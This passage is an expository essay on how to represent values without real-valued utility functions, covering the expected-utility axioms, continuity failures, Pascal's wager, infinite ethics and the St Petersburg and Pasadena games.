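# Representing values without real-valued utility functions: infinite values, tiny probabilities and expected-value agents

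## What a real-valued utility function is and which assumptions it needs

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number to every way things could turn out, multiplies each number by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest sum. The rule that assigns the numbers is the agent's utility function. In the standard theory this function is real-valued, which means that every number it assigns lies on the ordinary number line, so none is infinite.

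The theory works well for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella or how to invest. It breaks down or implies strange choices when an outcome might be infinitely good, when finite values can grow without limit, or when an enormous value has a tiny probability. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have proposed several ways to describe an agent's values without assigning one real number to each outcome. Most of these proposals give up some assumption that the ordinary utility function needs, so this section sets out those assumptions first.

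### A worked choice

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, as far as the agent cares. The last clause matters: an agent that minds breaking promises faces two different outcomes where an agent that cares only about money faces one. A prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Many authors write "lottery" or "gamble" instead. The probabilities can be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief; the arithmetic is the same. If u(o) is the number for outcome o, and P(o) is the probability of o in prospect X, then the expected value of X is

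EU(X) = Σ P(o) × u(o),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. An expected-value agent always picks the option with the highest such sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

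A utility function can reflect the fact that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, so utilities are not amounts of money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper cannot, although the average payout is 10,000 ducats for both.

### Order and distance

If the walker instead assigns 2 to wet, 4 to encumbered, and 8 to free and dry, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it is now the better choice, even though both sets of numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order.

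An ordinal ranking orders options from worse to better without showing how much better one is than another. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Expected values computed from ordinal numbers are meaningless, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can change which option has the higher expected value. An expected-value agent needs a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers also matter.

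The sizes of the gaps between the numbers determine which risks the walker will accept. On the first set of numbers, being encumbered is halfway between wet and free, so the walker finds it exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of free hands with a soaking otherwise. On the second set, it is a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance of free hands is enough to match it. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40 per cent chance of free hands, so the walker prefers to take the umbrella on the first set and leave it on the second.

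### The four axioms

The walker in the example can report utilities directly, which is a simplification. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead took an agent's preferences between prospects as given and asked which conditions on those preferences guarantee that a utility function exists.

A ≽ B means that the agent finds prospect A at least as good as prospect B, A ≻ B that it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B that it finds them equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B is a prospect that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to B. The probability of each outcome in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in A and B, with weights p and 1 − p. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes. One prospect gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Mixing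 the prospects with weights 0.6 and 0.4 produces probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options A and B, so that either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if they are equally good).

Transitivity rules out cycles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, keeps their order. That is, for any prospects A, B and C and any probability p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

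Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. The agent is then indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). If u represents the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The scale and zero point of u are therefore arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. This means no outcome has an absolute utility, and comparing utilities between agents requires further assumptions.

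The best-known objection is to the independence axiom. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais asked people to consider pairs of choices like this one, in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The change affects both options identically, so the switch violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the three sums can reproduce both choices. Some theorists answer that winning nothing after turning down a sure thing is worse than merely winning nothing, and redescribe the outcomes accordingly. Others have built theories that weaken the independence axiom. Infinite value conflicts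 with a different axiom, continuity.

### How continuity produces the number

The theorem's proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. In *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, Peterson first notes that a finite set of prizes must contain a best and a worst one, then uses these two as the endpoints of the utility scale.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows the next step. A traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. A mixture leads to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam. At p = 0 the mixture is worse than Bangkok, and at p = 1 it is better. Continuity guarantees a p at which the traveller is indifferent between the mixture and Bangkok. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because a higher chance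 of Cardiff always improves the mixture. If p is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4, which is three quarters of the way from u(Amsterdam) to u(Cardiff). If u(Amsterdam) were 1 and u(Cardiff) were 5 instead, u(Bangkok) would be 4.

The same method works for more complicated prospects, such as an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. Independence allows the traveller to replace Bangkok with the 3/4 mixture, which they value equally. If the traveller combines probabilities in the ordinary way, the result is a 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 7/8 chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam. The expected utility is also 7/8. Every prospect can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so maximising expected utility amounts to preferring the larger chance of the best outcome.

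Continuity is the step that can fail. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a paper on the design of artificial agents, introduces an "infinitely bad" outcome. Any prospect with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every prospect with none. If this outcome replaces Amsterdam, the mixture with Cardiff is worse than Bangkok for every p below 1. At p = 1 the mixture is just Cardiff, which is better than Bangkok, so no p yields indifference. No real number can be below 1 but greater than every other real number below 1, as Bangkok's utility on the old scale would have to be.

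This defines "infinitely bad" precisely in terms of preference, which is useful because theorists disagree about what utility is. Some think it measures something real, such as the strength of a desire or the goodness of an outcome, while others think it is only a convenient summary of preferences. On either view, an agent that treats something as infinitely bad in this sense violates continuity.

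### Why an agent should satisfy the axioms

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up worse off by its own standards. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a new academic who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

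An academic who foresees the whole scheme can escape it by stopping after the first trade. Gustafsson responds with a different sequence of offers. The dean first offers to settle on the full professorship for a small fee. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post and then the assistant post. The academic expects that refusing the first offer would lead to the associate post, which is worse than the full professorship minus the fee. So the academic pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the original contract for free.

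Gustafsson holds that compelling money-pump arguments support completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. His example is an agent that prefers two candy bars to one, prefers either to sudden death, and will not accept any chance of death for the second bar. This agent would pay the same fixed amount to remove any risk of death, however small, so an exploiter can collect the payment in return for almost nothing. But the agent does get a lower risk of death for its payment. Gustafsson concedes that the principle he needs here may therefore be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, though he still thinks it compelling. Of the four axioms, continuity thus has the weakest defence, and it is the one that reduces value to a single number.

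Everyday behaviour still gives the continuity axiom some support. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a small risk of being hit by a car.

Some conditions on choice are much weaker than the four axioms, and almost everyone accepts them. Statewise dominance is the principle that an option at least as good as another however things turn out is at least as good overall. Stochastic dominance compares probabilities instead of matching up the states. It counts an option as at least as good if, for every level of value, the option gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays nothing on heads and $12 on tails. The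 second bet stochastically dominates the first, since it offers the same chance of at least $10 and a better chance of $12, but it does not dominate statewise, because it does worse on heads. An expected-value agent respects both principles whenever there are finitely many outcomes. Both also make sense where expected utilities do not exist, so they are good tests for any replacement theory.

### Prospects with infinitely many outcomes

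Gustafsson restricts his claims to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and the four axioms support claims only about those prospects. The proof swaps outcomes for mixtures one at a time, and independence justifies any finite number of swaps but not infinitely many at once. Even if an agent satisfies all four axioms among finite prospects, they don't determine how it ranks a gamble that might go on for ever.

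The set of all outcomes can still be infinite, with no best member. Any two unequal outcomes can then be used to set the scale. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the traveller finds Cardiff exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of some better holiday, and otherwise Amsterdam, then that holiday has utility 10. If a one-in-a-million chance of a holiday is exactly as good as Cardiff, that holiday has utility 1,000,000. The four axioms set no upper limit on utility.

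Covering prospects with infinitely many outcomes requires further assumptions. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms that are necessary and sufficient for a real-valued utility function whose expectation is finite for every prospect in a given set. The axioms allow the set to include some prospects with infinitely many outcomes, and they do not require utility to stay below a fixed limit. However, the set must exclude any prospect whose expected utility would be infinite or undefined.

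### Reasons to do without such a function, and ways to do it

Someone designing an agent, or describing what a reasonable person values, may hesitate to require such a function because it fixes an exchange rate between any two goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility asks whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's. There may be no answer, but assigning utilities to the lives supplies one, because any two real numbers can be compared. Calibration by mixtures also fixes the odds at which the agent would gamble one life against the other.

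A real-valued utility function also cannot represent infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), mentions Pascal's Wager, in which eternal life is infinitely good and any non-zero probability of God's existence is reason enough to bet on it. Someone who reasons this way violates continuity. An engineer who wants a machine to put safety before any amount of performance also violates it, and Shakerinava and colleagues address this case.

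A third worry is that multiplying probability by utility lets a tiny chance of a huge benefit outweigh a sure one. Suppose a sure benefit has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0. A one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome with utility two billion then has an expected utility of 2, so the agent gives up the sure benefit. This can happen at even smaller probabilities if the utility can grow to match. Capping utility would prevent this, but a cap has its own drawback.

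The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates any one of the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, as *There are no coherence theorems* also notes. Rejecting any one axiom is therefore a possible way to avoid this representation.

If an agent satisfies the other three axioms but not continuity, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, it compares options by lists of numbers, using later entries only to break ties. Other theorists assign each option a single number but enlarge the number system to include infinite values.

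Without completeness, a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences in place of a single function. The agent ranks one option above another only when all the functions do, and otherwise it has no preference between them. Most decision theorists who allow such gaps say it must be possible to fill them without violating the other requirements of rationality.

An agent can also compare two options without first calculating the expected utility of each. Under a rule Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008, the agent takes the difference in utility between the options in each state of the world, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. That sum can be finite even when neither option has a finite expected utility.

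Finally, the objects being ranked can change. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had agents rank propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow", each of which covers many ways things could turn out. One of his axioms is that when two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks neither above both nor below both.

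## Infinite values: what goes wrong when infinity is added to the number line

The simplest way to describe an agent that values something infinitely is to keep the expected-value rule and allow infinite values. The extended real numbers are the ordinary number line with ∞ added at the top and −∞ at the bottom. Adding any ordinary number to ∞ gives ∞. Multiplying ∞ by any positive number also gives ∞, and by the usual convention multiplying it by zero gives zero. But ∞ − ∞ is undefined. If it equaled an ordinary number c, then subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give c + 1 = c.

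Pascal's wager is the standard test of what these rules do to an agent's choices.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in his notes for betting on God. He treats belief as a gamble and asks whether believing or not believing is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the usual modern version, which has three premises.

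The first premise is a table of payoffs, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) reads Pascal as saying that people wager for God by adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. On this reading, anyone who does not adopt it wagers against God.

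The second premise is that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p. p may be tiny, but it must be a real number, not an infinitesimal, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. The third premise is that rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

Wagering for God then has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞. Wagering against God has an expected utility of p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Suppose p is one in a billion, the religious life has utility −1,000,000 if there is no God, and the worldly life has utility 1,000,000 either way. Wagering for God still has the higher expected utility, because one billionth of ∞ is ∞, and adding a finite number to it leaves it unchanged.

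Critics have disputed every one of Pascal's premises. For a strict atheist, p is 0, so wagering for God is worth f₁ and wagering against is worth f₃, and nothing in the argument implies that f₁ is larger than f₃. Some philosophers doubt that a human could get infinite value even from an infinite reward. But using ∞ as a value causes problems even for someone who accepts all of Pascal's premises.

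### Why a coin toss is as good as a wager

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads and wagers against if it lands tails. The expected utility of this plan is 1/2 × ∞ plus half of a finite utility, which is ∞, so the plan is as good as wagering for God outright. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Hájek, who develops a point made earlier by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, calls these plans mixed strategies.

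He then argues that almost everything a person does is a mixed strategy. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God one day. If the probability of that is positive, having the beer has infinite expected utility too. The same goes for a devil worshipper who does everything possible to avoid belief. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent gives probability zero only to contradictions, and on that view every act has infinite expected utility.

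Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid. Under its premises, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but here every act ties for the highest. He also concludes that decision theory in general cannot use infinite utilities of this naive kind, because if all acts were equally good, practical reasoning would be useless, and it plainly isn't.

The tie also violates the independence axiom. Let S be certain salvation and D a sure dollar, so that S ≻ D. An equal mixture of S with itself is just S, while an equal mixture of S and D gives a half chance of salvation and otherwise a dollar. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first to the second, but both have expected utility ∞, so the agent is indifferent. For the same reason, it is indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of salvation and near certainty.

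Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal by considering what happens after the coin lands tails. The person faces the same choice again. If tossing was rational before, it is still rational, and someone who keeps tossing will eventually get heads with probability 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Robertson replied with a series of dice with increasing numbers of sides (4, 9, 16, and so on). A person who wagers for God only on rolling a one has a 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2 chance of never wagering. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised agent could roll dice at uncountably many moments, and would then be certain to wager at some point.

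This exchange is about where repeated tossing leads. A single toss is still no worse than a wager at the moment of choice, so a person with time for only one toss, say on their deathbed, has no reason to prefer the wager.

An obvious repair is a tie-breaking rule. George Schlesinger proposed that when expectations are infinite, the agent should choose the option with the best chance of the prize. Outright wagering then beats the coin, and the coin beats the die. Roy Sorensen called the rule ad hoc, since the usual arguments for maximising expected utility don't support it. An agent that follows the rule would also give up any finite good, including a cure for every disease, to raise its chance of salvation from 10 per cent to 10.0001 per cent.

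Pascal wanted infinity to have two properties that are hard to combine. Salvation was to be the best possible thing, so adding a unit of good to it should not change its value, and ∞ + 1 = ∞ satisfies this. But a 1/2 chance of salvation should be worth less than certain salvation, and 1/2 × ∞ = ∞ makes them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that mathematicians have since devised infinite numbers that shrink when halved, but that these numbers also grow when 1 is added to them.

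### Rival gods and infinite punishments

Pascal's table includes only one God, and Denis Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way. Suppose a person gives probability 0.09 to a God who saves only Catholics and 0.01 to a God who saves only Muslims. Living as a Catholic and living as a Muslim then both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility favors neither, even though the first God is nine times as probable. Rival gods are also easy to invent. James Cargile imagined, for every real number x, a God who would rather contemplate x than do anything else.

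A rival god whose rewards are finite does not cause a tie, and gods who would all save the same people do not conflict. The rival does not have to be a god, since a machine that produced infinite pleasure would also cause a tie.

Defenders of the wager usually respond that some gods are more probable than others. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis and therefore deserves the most credence. Even if they are right, the ranking of probabilities matters only to an agent that has adopted something like Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule, because 0.09 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞ in the extended reals.

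Infinite punishment causes a bigger problem for the theory than infinite reward. Suppose each of the two Gods damns the other's followers, and damnation has value −∞. The expected utility of the Catholic life is then 0.09 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞), or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and so is that of the Muslim life. An agent facing a tie can pick at random, knowing that no option is better. Here the rule can't compare the two lives, even though the Catholic life has nine times the Muslim life's chance of heaven and a ninth of its chance of hell.

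### The violation of continuity

An infinitely good outcome violates continuity, as the infinitely bad one did in the holiday example. Someone might prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, and be willing to give up the dollar for any chance of salvation, however small. No gamble between salvation and nothing would then be exactly as good to them as the dollar.

So no real number can be the utility of salvation. Set u(nothing) = 0 and u($1) = 1, and suppose that u(salvation) is some real number s, which must be above 1. A gamble with probability 1/(2s) of salvation and nothing otherwise then has an expected utility of 1/2, which is less than the dollar's utility of 1. But the person prefers that gamble to the dollar. A larger s leads to the same contradiction at a smaller probability.

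The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Pascal's first premise therefore conflicts with the continuity axiom, which the usual argument for his third premise depends on. Hájek answers that rationality doesn't require continuity.

Always taking the better chance of salvation, and using finite expected utility to settle ties, is also much less strange than calculating with ∞. This preference violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. An agent that calculates with ∞ is indifferent between a coin toss for salvation and a certainty of it. That indifference comes from the arithmetic of ∞, not from valuing something infinitely.

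### Infinite worlds

Infinity also enters decision theory through cosmology. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that some mainstream theories suggest space is infinite and holds infinitely many inhabited planets. Suppose an agent wants to maximize total welfare, counting each person equally. If infinitely many people have lives with a value of at least 1, and nobody's life is worse than neutral, the total is ∞.

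If the world contains infinitely many lives that are good enough for their total value to be ∞, the total stays at ∞ whether a disease that afflicts a million people is cured or spreads to a billion more. By this measure, no act with finite effects makes the world better or worse. Nick Bostrom called this infinitarian paralysis in "Infinite Ethics". If infinitely many lives are also bad enough, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the agent cannot even call its options equal.

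In Pascal's wager, the infinite value is a prize the agent might win. Here, the world already contains infinite value whatever the agent does, so any difference the agent could make leaves the total unchanged.

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare policies that affect all future generations. Suppose one policy produces utilities of 1, 1, 1, … and another produces 2, 2, 2, …, with one number for each period. After n periods the totals are n and 2n. Both totals grow without bound, so both streams have the standard sum ∞, even though the second is better in every period.

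Discounting and averaging are two common ways to get finite numbers back. If an economist discounts the future by, for instance, counting each period at 99 per cent of the one before, the streams sum to 100 and 200. But a benefit 1,000 periods away then counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today, only because it comes later. Long-run averages, which are 1 and 2 for these streams, avoid that bias. But 0, 1, 1, 1, … also has an average of 1, so an agent that goes by averages doesn't care whether the first generation gets anything. Ord's solution gives the streams infinite hyperreal values, which reflect finite differences as well as infinite ones.

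### Improvements and rearrangements

Averaging violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if some people are better off in one world than in another, and nobody is worse off, then the first world is better. Discounting instead violates impartiality, the requirement that it should not matter who has which level of welfare, or when, because a discounted sum changes when two generations swap levels of welfare.

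The two requirements are compatible when there are finitely many people, but they can conflict when there are infinitely many. Number the people 1, 2, 3, and so on. In the world Even, everyone with an even number has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In the world Fours, only people whose numbers are multiples of four have welfare 1, and everyone else has 0. Even is better by the Pareto principle, because persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in it and nobody is worse off. But both worlds have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so the people at each level in Even can be matched one-to-one with the people at that level in Fours. Rearranging people therefore turns Even into Fours, and if rearrangements never matter, the two worlds are equally good. Luc Van Liedekerke published this conflict in 1995, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying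 Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) gives a short general proof of it.

One way to keep the Pareto principle is to weaken impartiality, requiring only that rearranging finitely many people makes no difference. This weaker condition is consistent with Pareto, but as Goodman and Lederman recount, Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function can satisfy both, provided that people can have enough different levels of welfare. Their result rules out every formula that gives each world one real number, not just those that add up welfare. Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions do exist, but nobody can write one down, because the proofs that they exist give no way to construct them.

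Another weakening still allows infinite rearrangements of people but applies the same rearrangement to both worlds. If one world is at least as good as another, it must remain so after the rearrangement. This seems a minimal demand on anyone who claims not to favour particular people, but combined with the Pareto principle, it rules out a complete ranking of worlds.

In another world, Odd, the odd-numbered people have 1 and the rest have 0. If Even were better than Odd, Odd would also have to be better than Even, because swapping every odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one turns each world into the other. The same argument shows that Odd cannot be better than Even. If the two were equally good, Odd would be better than Fours, because Even is. But exchanging the odd-numbered people with the multiples of four turns Odd into Fours and Fours into Odd, so Fours would also have to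 be better than Odd. That is a contradiction too, so Even and Odd cannot be compared.

Goodman and Lederman credit this result to Amanda Askell. In *Pareto principles in infinite ethics* (2018), she defends the Pareto principle and accepts that incomparability between infinite worlds is ubiquitous.

The Pareto principle also implies that delaying a good future can make it worse. Ord compares the stream 1, 2, 3, … with 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which has the same periods in the same order after one neutral period. The delayed stream is also what remains after taking one unit from every period of the original, so it is worse by the Pareto principle. An agent that cares about every improvement must therefore care about the delay, even though adding a neutral period seems harmless.

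### Can a finite agent ignore infinity?

A natural reply is that people cannot affect infinitely many others, so they can ignore the infinite part of the world in their calculations. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many ways of extending additive ethics to infinite worlds support this reply. When an agent can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, these methods let it reason as if only that part existed. The million people with the disease count again, because the agent compares the worlds part by part and the distant galaxies are the same in both.

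Manheim and Sandberg (2021) argue from physics that the part that matters to any decision is finite. The speed of light limits how far an agent's influence can spread, and the physics of information limits how much value a physical being can place on anything. *The Upper Limit of Value*, a summary of their argument, describes the accessible universe as finite in volume, time and the information it can store. Their conclusion holds unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

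The "unless" brings the problem back. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a trillion to physics being wrong in a way that would let it do infinite good. If each of its options keeps some chance of doing that good, each has infinite expected utility, because any positive fraction of ∞ plus a finite amount is still ∞. Saving one life then ties with saving a thousand. The agent could break the tie with Schlesinger's rule, but then the slightest difference in the chance of an infinite result would outweigh any number of lives. If the agent also gives some credence to doing infinite harm, its expected utilities are undefined.

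Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that improbable scenarios of this kind leave substantial problems unsolved. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith 2022) argues that ethics has to deal with infinities in practice because we might have infinite influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for people who reject Pascal's argument. If they give a tiny probability to all of his premises being true, they still face the infinite expectations that follow from those premises. The entry calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

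The agent could avoid the problem by giving infinite influence a probability of exactly zero. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers a version of this move for troublesome gambles with finite payoffs. On some theories of evidence, people should give probability zero to whatever they know to be false, and perhaps they know that no one will ever play such a gamble. The agent might likewise know that it will never have infinite influence, but it would have to know that physics has no fundamental surprises left. A probability of zero is also hard to undo, because ordinary updating on evidence never raises it. And an agent that gives probability zero to something possible will accept bets that it might lose and cannot win.

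An agent that values how long the future lasts can face an infinite expected value even if it is certain that the future is finite. Ord gives the example of a civilisation that has the same unknown chance of ending each year. If that chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 per cent, the civilisation is certain to end, but its expected duration is infinite.

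## Finite values without a finite expectation: the St Petersburg game and unbounded utility

In Ord's example of the civilisation, each possible future has finite value, but the expected value is infinite because there is always a longer future to add to the sum and the probabilities shrink too slowly to offset the extra years. An agent whose utility function has no upper limit can therefore face an infinite expected value even if it treats no outcome as infinitely good.

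### The St Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gets a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The prize is worth 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on, which gives an expected utility of

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Half of all players win 2 units, and three quarters win 4 or less. An expected-value agent would still give up any finite amount of utility to play once.

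Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die and prizes in coins. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin toss and suggested that the usefulness of money grows more slowly than the amount. His version of the game pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in coins. If usefulness grows as the square root of the amount, the game is worth about as much as 2.9 coins for sure. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar proposal in 1738, using a logarithm instead of a square root.

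The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that these proposals deal only with the original prizes. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its logarithm to base 2. Prizes of $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 then have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and every later prize can likewise have twice the utility of the one before. That is why modern authors state the prizes in units of utility. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as extra years of happy life.

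An agent can also reach the conclusion without summing an infinite series. Suppose the game stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then. This shortened game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of 10. The full game pays at least as much however the coin lands, so by statewise dominance it is at least as good. The same comparison works for games that stop after a thousand tosses or a million. So the full game is better than any finite amount of utility, even for an agent that calculates expected utilities only when there are finitely many outcomes.

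Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying because nobody has an unlimited bank. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that accepting still has infinite expected utility if the agent assigns any positive probability to the offer being genuine.

### One unit more, and sums that depend on their order

In the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, every prize is worth one unit more than in the St Petersburg game. It is plainly the better game, but both have an expected utility of ∞, so the expected-value rule ranks them equally. The rule also ranks a ticket for the St Petersburg game equally with a coin toss for one, just as it ranked salvation equally with a coin toss for salvation.

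Statewise dominance favours Petrograd over St Petersburg. But suppose we alter Petrograd so that it pays one unit less than St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100, and one unit more in every other case. Neither statewise nor stochastic dominance now favours it, although it pays more unless the first heads comes on toss 100, which has a probability of less than one in a million trillion trillion. A theory that doesn't rank the altered game above St Petersburg is missing something.

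A worse case has no expected utility at all, finite or infinite. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe the Pasadena game, in which penalties alternate with rewards. If the first heads comes on toss n and n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units. If n is even, the player loses 2ⁿ/n units. Multiplying each payoff by its probability of 1/2ⁿ leaves the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …,

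which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. But the same terms can give another total. Take one positive term and then two negative ones, over and over:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting the first negative term in each group from the positive one leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …. Each of these terms is half the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is also half, about 0.35. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms can be reordered to give any total. The positive terms alone add up to ∞ and the negative terms alone to −∞, so to reach 345.68, for example, we add positive terms until the running total passes it, then negative terms until the total drops below it, and so on. The overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do, so the running total converges to 345.68.

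The definition of a prospect doesn't put its outcomes in any order, so it gives no reason to keep the order of the tosses and value the game at 0.69. In Nover and Hájek's story, the casino writes each payoff on a card, drops the cards, and stacks them in a different order. The game is still the same, because each card shows what the player gets if the first heads comes on a particular toss.

Kenny Easwaran observed that if a player commits in advance to a large enough number of plays, the average payoff per play is almost certain to be close to 0.69. This gives 0.69 some claim to be the value of the game over a long run without relying on the order of the cards, though someone who will play only once may reasonably ask why the long run matters.

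Colyvan replied that whether to play the Pasadena game is not a well-posed question. Hájek and Nover's *Perplexing expectations* (2006) defends the question and argues that the game is a bigger problem for decision theory than the St Petersburg game. The Altadena game makes this problem hard to dismiss. Its payoffs are each one unit higher than Pasadena's, so it is clearly better, but the expected-value rule can't explain why because neither game has an expected value.

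*Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a result by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms allow an agent to assign any finite values to the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. The agent can even value Pasadena above the other two, although Altadena pays more than Pasadena on every toss, and St Petersburg pays the same as Pasadena on the first toss and more on all the others. To rule out such valuations, a theory needs principles for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) examines one family of candidates. These principles require that adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, never changes the ranking of prospects, and that changing the sign of every payoff reverses it.

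The trouble is that some of the most natural principles of this kind contradict one another once value has no upper limit.

### A gamble better than each of its own outcomes

The St Petersburg game has infinite expected value but only finite prizes, so by expected value it is better than every prize it offers. James Joyce called this absurd for a bettor who values gambles only as a means to their prizes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive the same result without relying on expected utility theory.

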